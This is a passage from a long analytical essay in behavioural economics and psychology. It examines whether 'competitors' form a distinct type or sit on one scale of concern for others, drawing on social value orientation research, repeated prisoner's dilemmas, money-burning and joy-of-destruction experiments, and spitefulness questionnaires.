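Liu and colleagues call competitors unique because they come last on these measures. But individualists come between prosocials and competitors every time, which is the order that a single scale of concern for others predicts. Liu and colleagues also write in their summary that competitors trust less than both other groups, but the difference in general trust between competitors and individualists is not statistically significant (p = .858). The evidence that competitors trust less than individualists comes from the wallet questions. When Liu and colleagues classified people by the slider's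 labels instead, the difference for wallets in one's own community was no longer significant, though this comparison had only 192 competitors.

Averages for three groups can't show whether scores drop suddenly at the border between individualists and competitors, which would be better evidence that competitors are a separate type. The sizes of the gaps between groups don't help much either. For wallets in one's own community, the gap between individualists and competitors is about twice the gap between prosocials and individualists, but for general trust it is less than half as large.

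Liu and colleagues come closer to a test by comparing how well different predictors fit the data. The continuous slider angle fit better than the labels from either test on all four outcomes, by 22 to 138 BIC points. Sorting people into three groups therefore loses information about how mindful and trusting they are. This does not quite rule out an extra effect of being a competitor, since the angle could fit better just because it captures differences among prosocials and among individualists, who together make up over 97% of people on the slider. A direct test would check whether adding the competitor label to a model that already includes the angle improves the fit.

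The three groups are also ordered in how much they cooperate, with prosocials highest, individualists in the middle and competitors lowest. Liu and colleagues combined earlier studies of social dilemmas, in which each person does better by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Competitors cooperated 0.88 standard deviations less than prosocials and 0.34 less than individualists.

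The most direct way to look for types is to have an algorithm group people by their choices, without specifying the groups in advance. According to Liu and colleagues, Fehr, Epper and Senn did this with Swiss participants in 2023 and found three stable clusters: individualistic, altruistic and inequality-averse. Very few participants were spiteful, and they did not form a separate cluster. Liu and colleagues note that competitors are rare in Switzerland (4.9% on the Triple Dominance Measure) and propose repeating the study where they are more common. Until someone does, there is no good evidence of a gap in the distribution between individualists and competitors.

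### Refusing to cooperate with tit-for-tat

The best-known evidence that competitors differ from individualists comes from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A partner who plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous choice.

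Kuhlman and Marshello published an experiment in 1975 in which people played against partners with fixed strategies. Van Lange and Visser (1999), in *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, summarise the results:

| Partner's strategy | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | cooperate | cooperate much less | do not cooperate |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperate | cooperate | do not cooperate |
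| Never cooperates | stop cooperating | do not cooperate | do not cooperate |

Individualists cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner because it earns them more in the long run. How negative does the weight a person puts on their partner's payoff have to be before they would rather defect?

Over 30 rounds with the payoffs above, permanent cooperation gives both players 90. Permanent defection gives the player 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 29, for a total of 34, and the partner gets 29. Defection is better when

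34 + 29w > 90 + 90w

which means that w must be below −56/61, or about −0.92. Mild spite is not enough. With a weight of −0.4, permanent cooperation is worth 54 and permanent defection only 22.4.

This is because tit-for-tat keeps the two totals almost equal. When a player's total x is close to the partner's total y, x + w·y is close to (1 + w)·x, which rises with x for any weight above −1. A player can never get more than 5 ahead of a tit-for-tat partner. Permanent defection gives that lead, but a player who knows when the game ends can get the same lead by cooperating for 29 rounds and then defecting, which gives them 92 and the partner 87. Both totals are much higher than with permanent defection, so anyone with a weight above −1 prefers this strategy, and even a pure competitor would be indifferent between the two.

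A single scale with a threshold can therefore explain the experiment if competitors have weights close to −1 or lower. But it is hard to believe that everyone labelled a competitor has such a low weight. A weight just below −0.3 is enough for the label on the Triple Dominance Measure, and most of Liu and colleagues' competitors did not qualify as competitors by the slider's cut-off of −0.43.

The calculation assumes, however, that players know how the partner will respond. Someone who begins by defecting sees the partner defect in return, and has to risk cooperating to find out whether mutual cooperation is possible. Cooperating once against a defecting partner gives the player 0 and the partner 5, when both could have had 1. This lowers the player's utility by 1 − 4w, and each later round of mutual cooperation then adds 2 + 2w. An individualist makes up the loss in the first of those rounds.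 Someone with a weight of −0.5 needs three rounds, and someone with a weight of −0.8 needs about eleven. More spiteful people lose more by trying to cooperate and gain less if it works, so many could give up on cooperation even with weights well above −0.92.

Competitors may also expect worse of their partners. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which competitors were less accurate than individualists at predicting or learning a partner's preferences. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, and this assumption is wrong most often for members of the smallest group. Competitors could therefore make the most mistakes even if they have the same habit as everyone else.

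Competitors can also be induced to cooperate. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2001 study by Parks and Rumble found that competitors want a partner who returns cooperation at once but is slow to retaliate. A single weight on the partner's payoff predicts this. If a partner retaliates only after two consecutive defections, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and average 4 a round to the partner's 1.5. A pure competitor prefers this lead of 2.5 to the equal scores of permanent defection, so they cooperate in half of the rounds.

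A fixed weight explains the prosocials less well. Against a partner who always cooperates, cooperating is better than defecting only if 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must be above 0.67. Against a partner who never cooperates, it is better whenever w is above 0.25. Anyone with a fixed weight who cooperates with the first partner should therefore also cooperate with the second, but prosocials stop cooperating with the second. A dislike of inequality or a response to the partner's behaviour would explain this.

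### Avoiding tit-for-tat partners

Van Lange and Visser tested whether competitors also avoid people who play tit-for-tat. Their 135 participants chose between five versions of a prisoner's dilemma. In every version, a player who defected against a cooperator gained 50 points and the cooperator lost 50. If both cooperated, each gained 2 points in version 1 and 34 in version 5, and if both defected, each lost the same amount. Players therefore depended more on each other in the higher versions. The participant and the partner took turns choosing the version. Participants believed they were playing with other people in the session, but a computer played all three of the partner's strategies.

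| | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices out of 4, partner always cooperates | 2.80 | 2.86 | 2.30 |
| Cooperative choices out of 4, tit-for-tat | 2.78 | 2.54 | 1.68 |
| Cooperative choices out of 4, partner never cooperates | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Version chosen with tit-for-tat, 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.04 | 3.60 |
| Own average score with tit-for-tat | 13.26 | 10.41 | 2.54 |
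| Partner's average score with tit-for-tat | 12.20 | 9.77 | 1.53 |

Overall, prosocials and individualists did not differ significantly in how much they cooperated, and competitors cooperated less than both. The gap was widest with the tit-for-tat partner, but even there competitors cooperated in 42% of their choices, rather than refusing outright as they had in Kuhlman and Marshello's experiment. Unlike in that experiment, individualists cooperated with the unconditional cooperator as much as prosocials did. Van Lange and Visser suggest that a partner who can change the game has some power, which gives even selfish players a reason to be nice. Whether individualists behave like prosocials or like competitors seems to depend a good deal on the rules of the game.

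The competitors and the prosocials both finished about 1 point ahead of the tit-for-tat partner, but the competitors earned nearly 11 points less than the prosocials. Only someone who gave the partner's score a weight of about −1 or below would prefer the competitors' result. It seems more likely that the competitors misjudged the partner than that all 31 of them were willing to give up so many points without getting further ahead.

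A pure competitor has no reason to prefer one version to another, because matching choices leave the players level in all five versions and exploiting a cooperator always gives a lead of 100. This counts against part of Van Lange and Visser's explanation, which is that competitors choose lower versions because tit-for-tat never lets them get far ahead. Choosing a low version makes sense for a player who expects mutual defection and also cares about their own points, because they lose less there.

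Van Lange and Visser's other explanation, that competitors move away after repeated mutual defection, therefore seems better. With the tit-for-tat partner, people who cooperated more also tended to choose higher versions (a correlation of 0.68). Avoidance may then result from cooperating less, so it adds little independent evidence that competitors are unique. Competitors were also avoidant only relative to other people, since their average choice of 3.60 was above the middle version.

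### Response times, patience and bargaining

A threshold alone can't explain response times. Liu and colleagues cite three studies, published between 1988 and 1993, in which competitors took longer than individualists to make choices that affected another person. Their explanation is that an individualist can ignore the other person's payoff, while a competitor has to weigh two amounts. Prosocials also have to weigh two amounts, so by this reasoning they should be slow too, and individualists should be the fastest of the three.

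If speed rose or fell steadily with w, individualists would be in the middle. But speed could depend on how far w is from zero, and then one scale is enough. If there is a difference in kind here, it is between people who look at the other's payoff, including both competitors and prosocials, and people who don't.

In *The role of social value orientation on delay discounting in a group context*, Roth, Loya and Yi (2022) studied choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, with rewards going to both the participant and another person. Competitors were the least willing to wait, and prosocials and individualists did not differ. The effect was small, with orientation accounting for about 5% of the variation.

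A fixed weight predicts no difference when both people receive equal amounts. An amount M for each is worth (1 + w)·M, so for anyone with a weight above −1, the weight multiplies the sooner and later rewards equally and cannot change which one is better. One scale could still explain the result with the extra assumption that people are less willing to wait when the stakes are small, as researchers on patience have often found. A shared reward of 10 each is worth 15 to someone with a weight of 0.5, 10 to an individualist and only 2 to someone with a weight of −0.8, so competitors might consider it hardly worth waiting for. They might also be less patient in general, or doubt that the later reward will arrive.

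In their second study, Roth and colleagues asked some participants to imagine that the other person was someone they disliked. This spread people more evenly across the three orientations. Many people evidently make competitive choices when they dislike the other person, so the label "competitor" describes an attitude to a particular person as well as a stable trait. Competitors were again less patient than prosocials, but any scale on which patience rises with w would predict this difference. The comparison also leaves out individualists.

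Liu and colleagues also mention a negotiation experiment in which competitors made higher opening demands than the other groups and then larger concessions. Starting higher left competitors more room to concede, which could explain why people who care most about winning conceded more. These results don't require a threshold, since opening demands could rise steadily as w falls.

### What is lost by calling both groups "proself"

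Many researchers combine individualists and competitors into one group, called "proselfs", and compare it with prosocials. Competitors are often too few to analyse separately, and the two groups behave alike in many games. *Emotional reactions of peers influence decisions about fairness in adolescence*, for example, merged them to compare self-interest with collective interest. Its sample was 35% prosocials, 50% proselfs and 15% unclassified.

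*Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* describes proselfs, the group that combines individualists and competitors, as people who try to maximise their own outcomes while largely ignoring those of others. This fits individualists well but not competitors, who pay close attention to the other person's outcome.

The difference matters especially in research on fairness, which often uses the ultimatum game. An individualist accepts 2 out of 10, because 2 is better than nothing. A competitor who puts a weight of −0.5 on the other person's payoff rejects it, because 2 − 0.5 × 8 is −2. Many prosocials also reject it, because they dislike inequality. Merging individualists and competitors as "proselfs" therefore combines the people most willing to accept a low offer with some of the least willing. In Liu and colleagues' sample, competitors made up 30%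 of the proselfs. If every competitor rejected the offer and every individualist accepted it, the proselfs would have a rejection rate of 30%, even though the rate would be 100% for competitors and 0% for individualists.

That rate would also depend on the test. On the slider, only 6% of the proselfs in the same sample were competitors, so two studies of "proselfs" may be about rather different people. The country matters too, since the share of competitors varied so much between Sweden and South Africa.

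Merging competitors with individualists can also suggest the wrong cause for low cooperation. In Van Lange and Visser's experiment, individualists with a tit-for-tat partner averaged 2.54 cooperative choices out of 4, compared with 2.78 for prosocials. Combining them with competitors, who account for most of the shortfall, would lower the average to 2.16 and make selfish people in general seem to respond poorly to reciprocity. Someone trying to increase cooperation would then overlook reciprocity as a remedy, though it works for most selfish people, and would not see why it fails with the rest. Liu and colleagues add that one person who persistently refuses to cooperate can discourage a whole group.

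Combining individualists and competitors into one group, "proselfs", sometimes loses little information. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* used the Triple Dominance Measure and at first treated prosocials, individualists and competitors separately, but found that only the difference between prosocials and proselfs mattered. Prosocials put more weight on values such as helping others and treating people equally, and less on pleasure, achievement and power. Individualists and competitors did not differ detectably, even on power, which competitors might be expected to value more because they want to be ahead of others. A small number of competitors could hide a modest difference, which is a reason to report the three groups separately before deciding to combine two of them.

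## Experiments in which people pay to destroy

The slider test has only one item on which hurting the other person costs anything, but economists have built experiments around that choice. In money-burning games, some players have more than others, and players can destroy part of one another's money, usually at a cost to themselves. Joy-of-destruction games are the same, except that players start with amounts that are equal, or equal on average. Nobody receives the destroyed money, and the victim has done nothing wrong. Experiments on punishing wrongdoers are less useful here, because provocation mixes spite with anger and a wish to enforce rules.

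*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants, more than half of them on these two games. People destroyed something on about 30% of the occasions when they could, and destroyed about 20% of what they were allowed to. Studies that found more destruction were no more likely to be published. The 30% average includes people who were envious, afraid or feuding, so it is not an estimate of how many people are spiteful.

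The motives that could explain a player's choice depend on the details of the game. Envy can explain taking from someone richer, but only until the two are level. A person who pays to take from an equal wants either a lead or the other's loss. If they pay at least as much as the other person loses, they gain no lead, so only wanting the other's loss can explain the choice. Taking from someone already far behind rules out envy and the wish simply to be in front, but the person may still want the largest possible lead.

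### Burning the money of richer players

*Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) reports the first money-burning game, played by 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Players first bet for ten rounds. Two of the four, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, had 130 units to bet in each round, while the others had 100. The same two then received a gift of 500 units. They ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. All four could see each other's totals and knew who had received the gifts. Players could then burn one another's money, paying 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units for each unit burned, depending on the session.

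In all, 62.5% of players burned other players' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. Confusion explains little of this. When players were given an extra spoken explanation and those who seemed not to have understood were excluded, 58% still burned money.

The burners tended to target richer players. Most of them, 71% of those with gifts and 81% of those without, burned the richest of the other three at least as much as the second richest, and the second richest at least as much as the poorest. The correlation between a player's wealth rank and how heavily others burned them was 0.58. Random burning would also take more from richer players, because they have more to lose, but in simulations it produced a correlation of only 0.16. The burners' own wealth made no difference to how much they burned.

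This looks like envy, but players couldn't aim for equality because all four chose at once without knowing what the others would burn. Fairness also seems to have mattered. Players without gifts burned money from gifts much more readily than money from bets, and Zizzo and Oswald conclude that many burners cared whether the other person deserved the money. Their data can't fully separate envy from fairness, because nearly all the rich players had received gifts.

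Grosch and Rau (2020) found a similar effect of unfairness. They paid a randomly chosen half of their workers by performance and paid the other half nothing. The unpaid workers destroyed more than workers in control groups with fairer pay, whether or not they generally disliked inequality. In the control groups, workers destroyed mainly because they disliked inequality.

About 15% of the burners who had received gifts burned the poorer players as much as the other rich player, or more, which neither envy nor fairness explains. They may have been acting out of spite or taking revenge in advance. One player who had received a gift and won the most wrote of expecting to be "fried" by the others and frying them first.

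*Fear the evil eye* helps to separate these explanations with a version of the experiment in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so a player whose burning counted couldn't lose anything to the others. Almost half the players still burned others' money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings. Revenge in advance therefore can't explain most of the burning, but envy and fairness can, since about three quarters of players still targeted the richest most.

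In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, the share of players who burned anything did not fall as the price rose from 0.02 to 0.25. If players had fixed weights, this would mean that hardly anyone's weight lay between −0.25 and −0.02, and the hypothesis of distinct types predicts such a gap. But the test is weak, with only 116 players spread over four prices, and some of them may not have faced a real price. Just over a quarter ended with a negative balance, which the experimenters raised to zero, so anyone who expected this could burn more for free. The average amount burned did fall, from about 940 units at prices up to 0.1 to about 525 at 0.25. People who enjoy burning something but care less about how much would behave this way.

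### Taking from an equal

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove envy by giving players the same income on average. In each round, the 40 students earned money by filling in one to three questionnaires about magazine advertisements, with the number drawn at random. They could then destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's money for free. They knew their own earnings but not their partner's.

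Players destroyed some of their partner's money in only 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see exactly what they had destroyed. In another treatment, a random loss also reduced the partner's money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the player had caused the loss. Players in that treatment destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this destruction to a pleasure in being nasty. Players who had earned little in a round, and could expect to be poorer than their partner, destroyed no more than others, which is evidence against envy as the motive. They think it also makes a wish to be ahead an incomplete explanation, but that does not follow. A competitive player who puts a fixed negative weight on the partner's earnings would destroy as readily after a good round as after a bad one. Because destruction was free, even the slightest negative weight would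 be enough to motivate it.

In Abbink and Herrmann's *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), two players with equal amounts of money played once, and each could pay 0.2 units for every unit taken off the other's payoff. According to Jeon and Mago's (2026) review of the field in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, 10% of players destroyed money when the victim would know who had done it, and 25.8% did so when chance might have destroyed the money anyway.

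Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014), in *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, ran a joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders from two areas of southern Namibia. One area had less productive land than the other, but Jeon and Mago describe the two as culturally and politically alike. Destroying again cost a player less than the victim lost. In the less productive area, 40% of players chose to destroy, compared with 23.3% in the other. Prediger and his colleagues attribute the difference to long experience of scarcity and competition.

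*Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) reports the highest rate of unprovoked attacks on an equal, from an experiment in villages in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. One player could trust another with 50 rupees, and the second could share the proceeds or keep everything. An uninvolved third player could then pay 2 rupees to make the second lose 10. When the second player shared, all three had 100 rupees and there was nothing to punish, yet between 61% and 73% of the third players still paid to reduce the second player's money.

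When asked why they had reduced another person's payoff, some participants said they wanted to lower the other "compared to me" or to defeat them, which describes a wish to be ahead. Others said they enjoyed seeing somebody lose and go home, which describes spite. Fehr and colleagues call both spite, because they define it as a desire to reduce another person's payoff to improve one's relative position.

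| Study | Price of harm | What players knew about who was ahead | Destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | everyone's total | 62.5% |
| Abbink and Sadrieh | 0 | own income; equal on average | 8.5% of decisions openly, 39.4% hidden |
| *The moral costs of nastiness* | 0.2 | equal | 10% openly, 25.8% hidden |
| Prediger and colleagues | below 1 | equal | 23.3% and 40% |
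| Fehr and colleagues, third players | 0.2 | equal | 61% to 73% |

None of the results in the table can separate spite from a wish to be ahead. Jeon and Mago write that equal endowments remove inequality as a motive, and that anonymity prevents status-seeking. Equal endowments do rule out envy, but a player who destroys the other's money still ends up ahead, and can enjoy that without ever learning the other player's name.

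### Fear of the other player

In most of these games both players can destroy money, so a player may attack because they expect an attack. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 85.7% of the players who destroyed money openly expected the other player to destroy theirs, as did 56.3% of the destroyers who could hide what they had done. In the poorer area in the Namibian game, 93% of people who expected to lose money destroyed the other player's money, compared with 22% of those who didn't expect a loss. In the richer area the figures were 69% and 7%.

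These beliefs may be partly a consequence of spite, since someone who wants to destroy can easily assume that others do too. It is more informative to let only one player destroy. Jeon and Mago report four experiments of this kind:

| Experiment | When both could attack | When only one could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 77.8% | 0% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | about half | 4% |
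| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | | 15.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | | 11% |

In the first two experiments, striking first protected the attacker, so fear had more influence than in an ordinary joy-of-destruction game. In the fourth, more than 400 Americans were each paired with someone they knew nothing about and who couldn't harm them. Although destruction was free, about nine in ten did no harm.

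Levine's model, in which nearly three quarters of people put a negative weight on a stranger's payoff, predicts far more harm than this. The 11% figure is much closer to what Kerschbamer and Müller found in Germany, where about 13% of the panel were malevolent towards someone who had less than they did.

### Does a task that offers only harm invite harm?

A participant whose only button destroys a stranger's money may press it because there is nothing else to do, or because they think the experimenter expects it. Karakostas and colleagues accept that a desire to do something could explain some destruction in the simplest games, but argue that it can't explain the differences between treatments, such as the rise in destruction when players can hide what they did. They also note that Sadrieh and Schröder tried to control for this desire in a 2016 experiment and still found destruction.

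Boredom seems to affect how much players destroy. Jeon and Mago report that a 2022 study by Müller, Schwieren and Spitzer reduced destruction significantly by giving players another activity alongside the game. Destruction fell to almost zero when the researchers described the money as the group's common property. Abbink and Sadrieh had anticipated the problem of boredom and placed the destruction decision among long questionnaires, so boredom is a less convincing explanation of their results.

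The evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that people destroy to please the experimenter. Vorlaufer had 480 people in rural Namibia play under different degrees of anonymity. The rate of destruction was lowest, at 15.8%, when participants had to tell the experimenter in person what they had chosen, which is when a wish to please the experimenter should have raised it most. The rate was 29.8% when participants were anonymous only to each other, and 19.4% when they were anonymous to everyone. However, Karakostas and colleagues find that people destroy more when an authority presses them to, so they do respond to explicit instructions.

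The wording of the choice can also make harm seem normal, even to participants who aren't trying to please the experimenter. The Indian research allows a rough check. Besides the game with a third player, Fehr and colleagues report an experiment by Hoff and Pandey in which each person chose once between two divisions of money. Neither option meant doing nothing, so a wish to do something was no reason to pick the harmful division.

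| What the chooser could do | High caste | Low caste |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the other from 90 to 70 and keep 90 | 42% | 21% |
| Give up 10 of 110 to lower the other from 180 to 100 | 44% | 29% |
| Give up 10 of 160 to lower the other from 160 to 100 | 30% | 33% |
| Give up 10 of 160 to raise the other from 100 to 150 | 83% | 53% |

In the third choice the two people would otherwise be equal, and the price of harm is 0.17, close to the third players' 0.2. About a third of people chose the harm, roughly half the share among the third players. The comparison is imperfect because people in this experiment knew that the other person came from their own village and had the same caste status, but it suggests that giving someone the role of punisher produces a good deal of punishment. The third players also had to decide in advance how to respond to each thing the second player might do, which could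 also have raised their rate of punishment, since Karakostas and colleagues find that this method increases destruction.

Even so, a third is too many to explain by boredom. Envy and a dislike of inequality can't explain it either, because these people gave up an equal division to get ahead. Karakostas and colleagues also count it as burning when someone choosing between ready-made divisions picks one that lowers the other's payoff without raising their own. Their examples include an experiment by Beckman, Formby, Smith and Zheng (2002).

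The best way to answer the objection is to offer giving, taking and doing nothing at the same price. Offerman's experiment did this, and 17% of players still paid to harm the other player after a loss caused by chance. But these players were behind, so they may have acted out of envy.

In Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000), players in some conditions could redistribute or steal money as well as burn it. Players with an undeserved advantage stole substantially more than those who had gained theirs fairly. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that the undeservedly advantaged players expected the others to attack them. Stealing also earns the thief money, which burning does not, so it isn't evidence of spite.

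### Hiding behind chance

People destroy more of another player's money when the loss could be blamed on chance, even in a game they play only once. If they put a fixed negative weight on that player's money, they would destroy less. Suppose paying 1 destroys 5, but chance would have destroyed the same money anyway one time in three. The payment then removes only 3.33 on average, so the price of destroying each unit rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Anyone with a weight between −0.3 and −0.2 should then stop destroying.

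Abbink and Herrmann attribute the increase to a lower moral cost of being nasty when the victim might have lost the money anyway. People also destroy more when they share responsibility with others. Jeon and Mago report that in experiments by Bauer and colleagues with over 10,000 participants, the destruction rate rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups. In the combined data of Karakostas and colleagues, people destroyed about 15% less often when other participants could see what they did, but this result was only marginally significant.

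So open choices underestimate how many people would like a stranger to have less. Some people who do nothing are indifferent, while shame or conscience restrains others. But this does not show that altruism and spite are two dimensions, with restraint as one and hostility as the other. People also give less in dictator games when they have an excuse, and a single scale predicts both less giving and more harming when something makes people less kind.

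### When harm costs as much as it takes away

Experimenters have rarely used the only prices that could separate spite from a wish to be ahead, those at which a player gives up at least as much as another person loses. Jeon and Mago know of only one such study, by Müller and colleagues, in which a player gave up as much as each other group member lost. Destroying at that price gives no lead to a player who compares themselves with the group's average, but a player who adds up everyone's losses still causes more total harm than they pay for. The game also had several rounds, so some of the destruction could have been retaliation.

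Fehr and colleagues describe the clearest result, which comes from a public goods game that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher published in 2005. About 13% of the players contributed nothing and then paid to reduce the income of people who had contributed. They were already ahead of their victims, so envy was not the reason. They did this only when the victim lost more than they paid, and this kind of punishment disappeared when each dollar spent removed only one dollar.

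Fehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the punishers wanted a bigger lead. Mild spite explains the result equally well, because a mildly spiteful person also stops punishing before the price reaches 1. The result does show that nobody in the experiment clearly resembled Schopenhauer's malicious man. One experiment can't prove that such people don't exist, but nobody has yet found a substantial number of them.

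Other evidence on price is less precise. Karakostas and colleagues find that people in money-burning and joy-of-destruction games destroy less often when it costs them something, but the data record only whether there was a cost, not how large it was. According to Jeon and Mago's summary of a 2023 study, Masclet and Rebière found that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real than when the choices were hypothetical, but responded to the price in much the same way.

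### Choosing to be ahead

If people prefer being ahead, they should also show it when nobody is destroying anything. In *Equity Aversion*, Fershtman, Gneezy and List (2012) changed dictator and trust games so that players could compete for resources. Players made an extra effort to get a larger share at the other's expense when they could do so in a socially acceptable way. Models in which people dislike being ahead do not explain this. The study's title refers to a "desire to be ahead" that operates within social norms. However, the effort also earned players more money, which an individualist would work for too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will accept being ahead than that they will give up money to get ahead.

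In a coordination game that Hoff and Pandey ran in India, a player could pay to get ahead of a partner. The two players earned 10 each if both cooperated and 7 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 3. Defecting against a cooperator therefore costs 3 and takes 7 from the partner, a price of harm of 3/7. It is worthwhile only for someone who puts a weight below −0.43 on the partner's payoff.

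After five rounds with the same partner, 67% of low-caste pairs were cooperating, but only 19% of high-caste pairs were. Fehr and colleagues doubt that pessimism was the cause, because even when their partner had cooperated in the first round, high-caste players were less likely than low-caste players to go on cooperating. The high-caste players may have wanted to be ahead or been especially afraid of being the one left with 3. A player who defects out of that fear dislikes being behind but doesn't necessarily enjoy being ahead.

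Actual competition also seems to encourage harm. Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge had people compete and then play a joy-of-destruction game. According to Jeon and Mago, winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did. Winners had no defeat to avenge and no reason to envy a loser, though some may have expected the losers to attack them.

### One scale, types or two dimensions?

A single fixed weight can't account for these results, because how often people do the same sort of harm varies with fear, scarcity, unfairness and the chance to hide. But each of these influences could move people along one scale, as provocation does in Charness and Rabin's model. There is no good evidence for distinct types of people. The only sign of a gap between types is that people in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment destroyed about as much when the price rose, and this has simpler explanations in how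 the experiment was designed.

To support two dimensions, an influence would have to change only helping or only harming. Jeon and Mago describe two possible examples. In work by Zhang, Brown and Xie, religious cues made people more generous in the dictator game but did not reduce destruction. Lohmann and colleagues studied Chinese students before and after the outbreak of COVID-19, and found that greater exposure to the virus increased antisocial behaviour without a matching change in prosocial behaviour. These results suggest two dimensions, but a single scale can also produce them if an influence affects only people near one end. For example, someone whose weight falls from 0 to −0.3 starts to harm others, but gives nothing either before or after the change.

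The results of Hoff and Pandey's experiment point slightly in the same direction. Among high-caste players, 83% gave up 10 to raise a poorer person's payoff by 50, and 30% gave up 10 to lower an equal's by 60. Nobody who put the same weight on another person's payoff when level as when ahead would do both, so the two shares should total at most 100%. They total 113%, but different people made the two choices, with only 30 in each group, so the excess could easily be chance. Among low-caste players the shares total 86%, which is consistent with one scale.

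These results therefore favour a single scale of concern for others, on which a person's position depends on the circumstances. Most people have zero or positive concern for a stranger who is no richer than they are and poses no threat, while a minority have mildly negative concern. However, most of these experiments let people harm but not help, so they measure only the lower half of the scale and are a weak test of whether spite and altruism are separate motives.

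## Whether generous people are less spiteful

If spite is negative altruism, helping and harming measured in the same people should in principle correlate at −1. Researchers find much weaker correlations, many of them close to zero. These are evidence for two motives only if a single scale would produce stronger correlations in practice.

### How strong a correlation one scale predicts

Measurement error weakens any correlation. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Two measures can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of −1 would be measured as about −0.65.

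As in the earlier example of 50 givers and 10 takers, rarity weakens it much further when the measures are yes-or-no acts. Suppose the weight w follows a bell curve. People give if they are more than half a standard deviation above the average, which is 31% of them, and destroy if they are more than one and a half below it, which is 7%. Nobody does both. If p is the share who give and q the share who destroy, the correlation between the two acts is

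r = −√[p·q / ((1 − p)·(1 − q))]

which is only −0.18 here. If one answer in twenty is also a slip, the correlation shrinks to −0.12 and about 2% of people appear to do both. A study would need more than 500 participants to have a good chance of distinguishing −0.12 from zero.

Researchers can correct for rarity with the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how the traits behind two yes-or-no acts are related. It assumes that both traits follow bell curves, and spite may not. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) repeatedly let people harm an anonymous victim at no cost to themselves and without the victim finding out. Most people behaved consistently, and most did either no harm or as much as they could. This split could reflect two types of people, but it could also arise if the weight people put on others' welfare followed a bell curve, because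 anyone with even a slightly negative weight should do the maximum when harm is free. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the bell-curve assumption holds for spite.

Tests with a fixed menu of divisions, by contrast, build in a negative correlation between generosity and spite. On each item of the Triple Dominance Measure, picking the prosocial option rules out picking the competitive one, so people who make more prosocial choices have fewer items left for competitive ones. Even if everyone answered at random, the two counts would correlate at −0.5, so a strong negative correlation on such a test reflects its format more than people's motives.

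People who like to do something rather than nothing create a third distortion. In the earlier population, 31% give, 7% destroy and nobody does both. If a tenth of that population is replaced with people who take every action offered, and so both give and destroy, the correlation between giving and destroying rises from −0.18 to 0.21. Generosity and destruction can therefore correlate positively even when nine people in ten fit a single scale perfectly.

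If the correlation between generosity and spite stayed near zero after correction for measurement error and the rarity of spite, that would be evidence against a single scale. Finding people who reliably both help and harm the same kind of person would be stronger evidence.

### What questionnaires find

The rarity of spiteful acts is less of a problem in questionnaires, because people who would never destroy a stranger's money can still differ in how much the idea appeals to them. Marcus and colleagues published the Spitefulness Scale in 2014, after testing it on 946 American students and 297 other adults. Its 17 items are about harming others at some loss or risk to oneself. In one, respondents say whether they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two, which is a price of harm of 0.5.

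Spiteful people scored lower on agreeableness, the personality trait that covers warmth and consideration for others, and were less prone to guilt. They scored higher on aggression and psychopathy. A single scale of concern for others predicts this pattern, but questionnaires could produce it even if spite and altruism were separate motives. People who want to look good will claim to be kind and deny being spiteful. Agreeableness scales also usually include reverse-scored statements about being cold or quarrelsome, so a low score partly measures hostility.

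The items on the Spitefulness Scale are also mainly about people the respondent dislikes or finds annoying. A high score may reflect strong reactions to such people without any ill will towards strangers.

Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2018) studied nine traits, including spitefulness, egoism, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and found that one common factor accounted for much of what the traits share. They call this factor the dark core of personality and define it as a tendency to put one's own utility first while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that justify doing so. In a sample of 1,261 people, spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism.

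This definition covers both people who disregard harm to others, whose weight w is about zero, and people who provoke it, whose w is negative. Because both groups score high on the factor, it can't show whether spite is an extreme form of indifference or a separate motive that is more common among selfish people. The high correlation with psychopathy is compatible with either, since psychopathy scales measure callousness as well as cruelty.

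People who score high on the dark factor also tend to score low on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. But honesty-humility is mostly about not exploiting people, and a fair person may never give anything away. Testing whether generous people are less spiteful therefore requires a measure of active goodwill.

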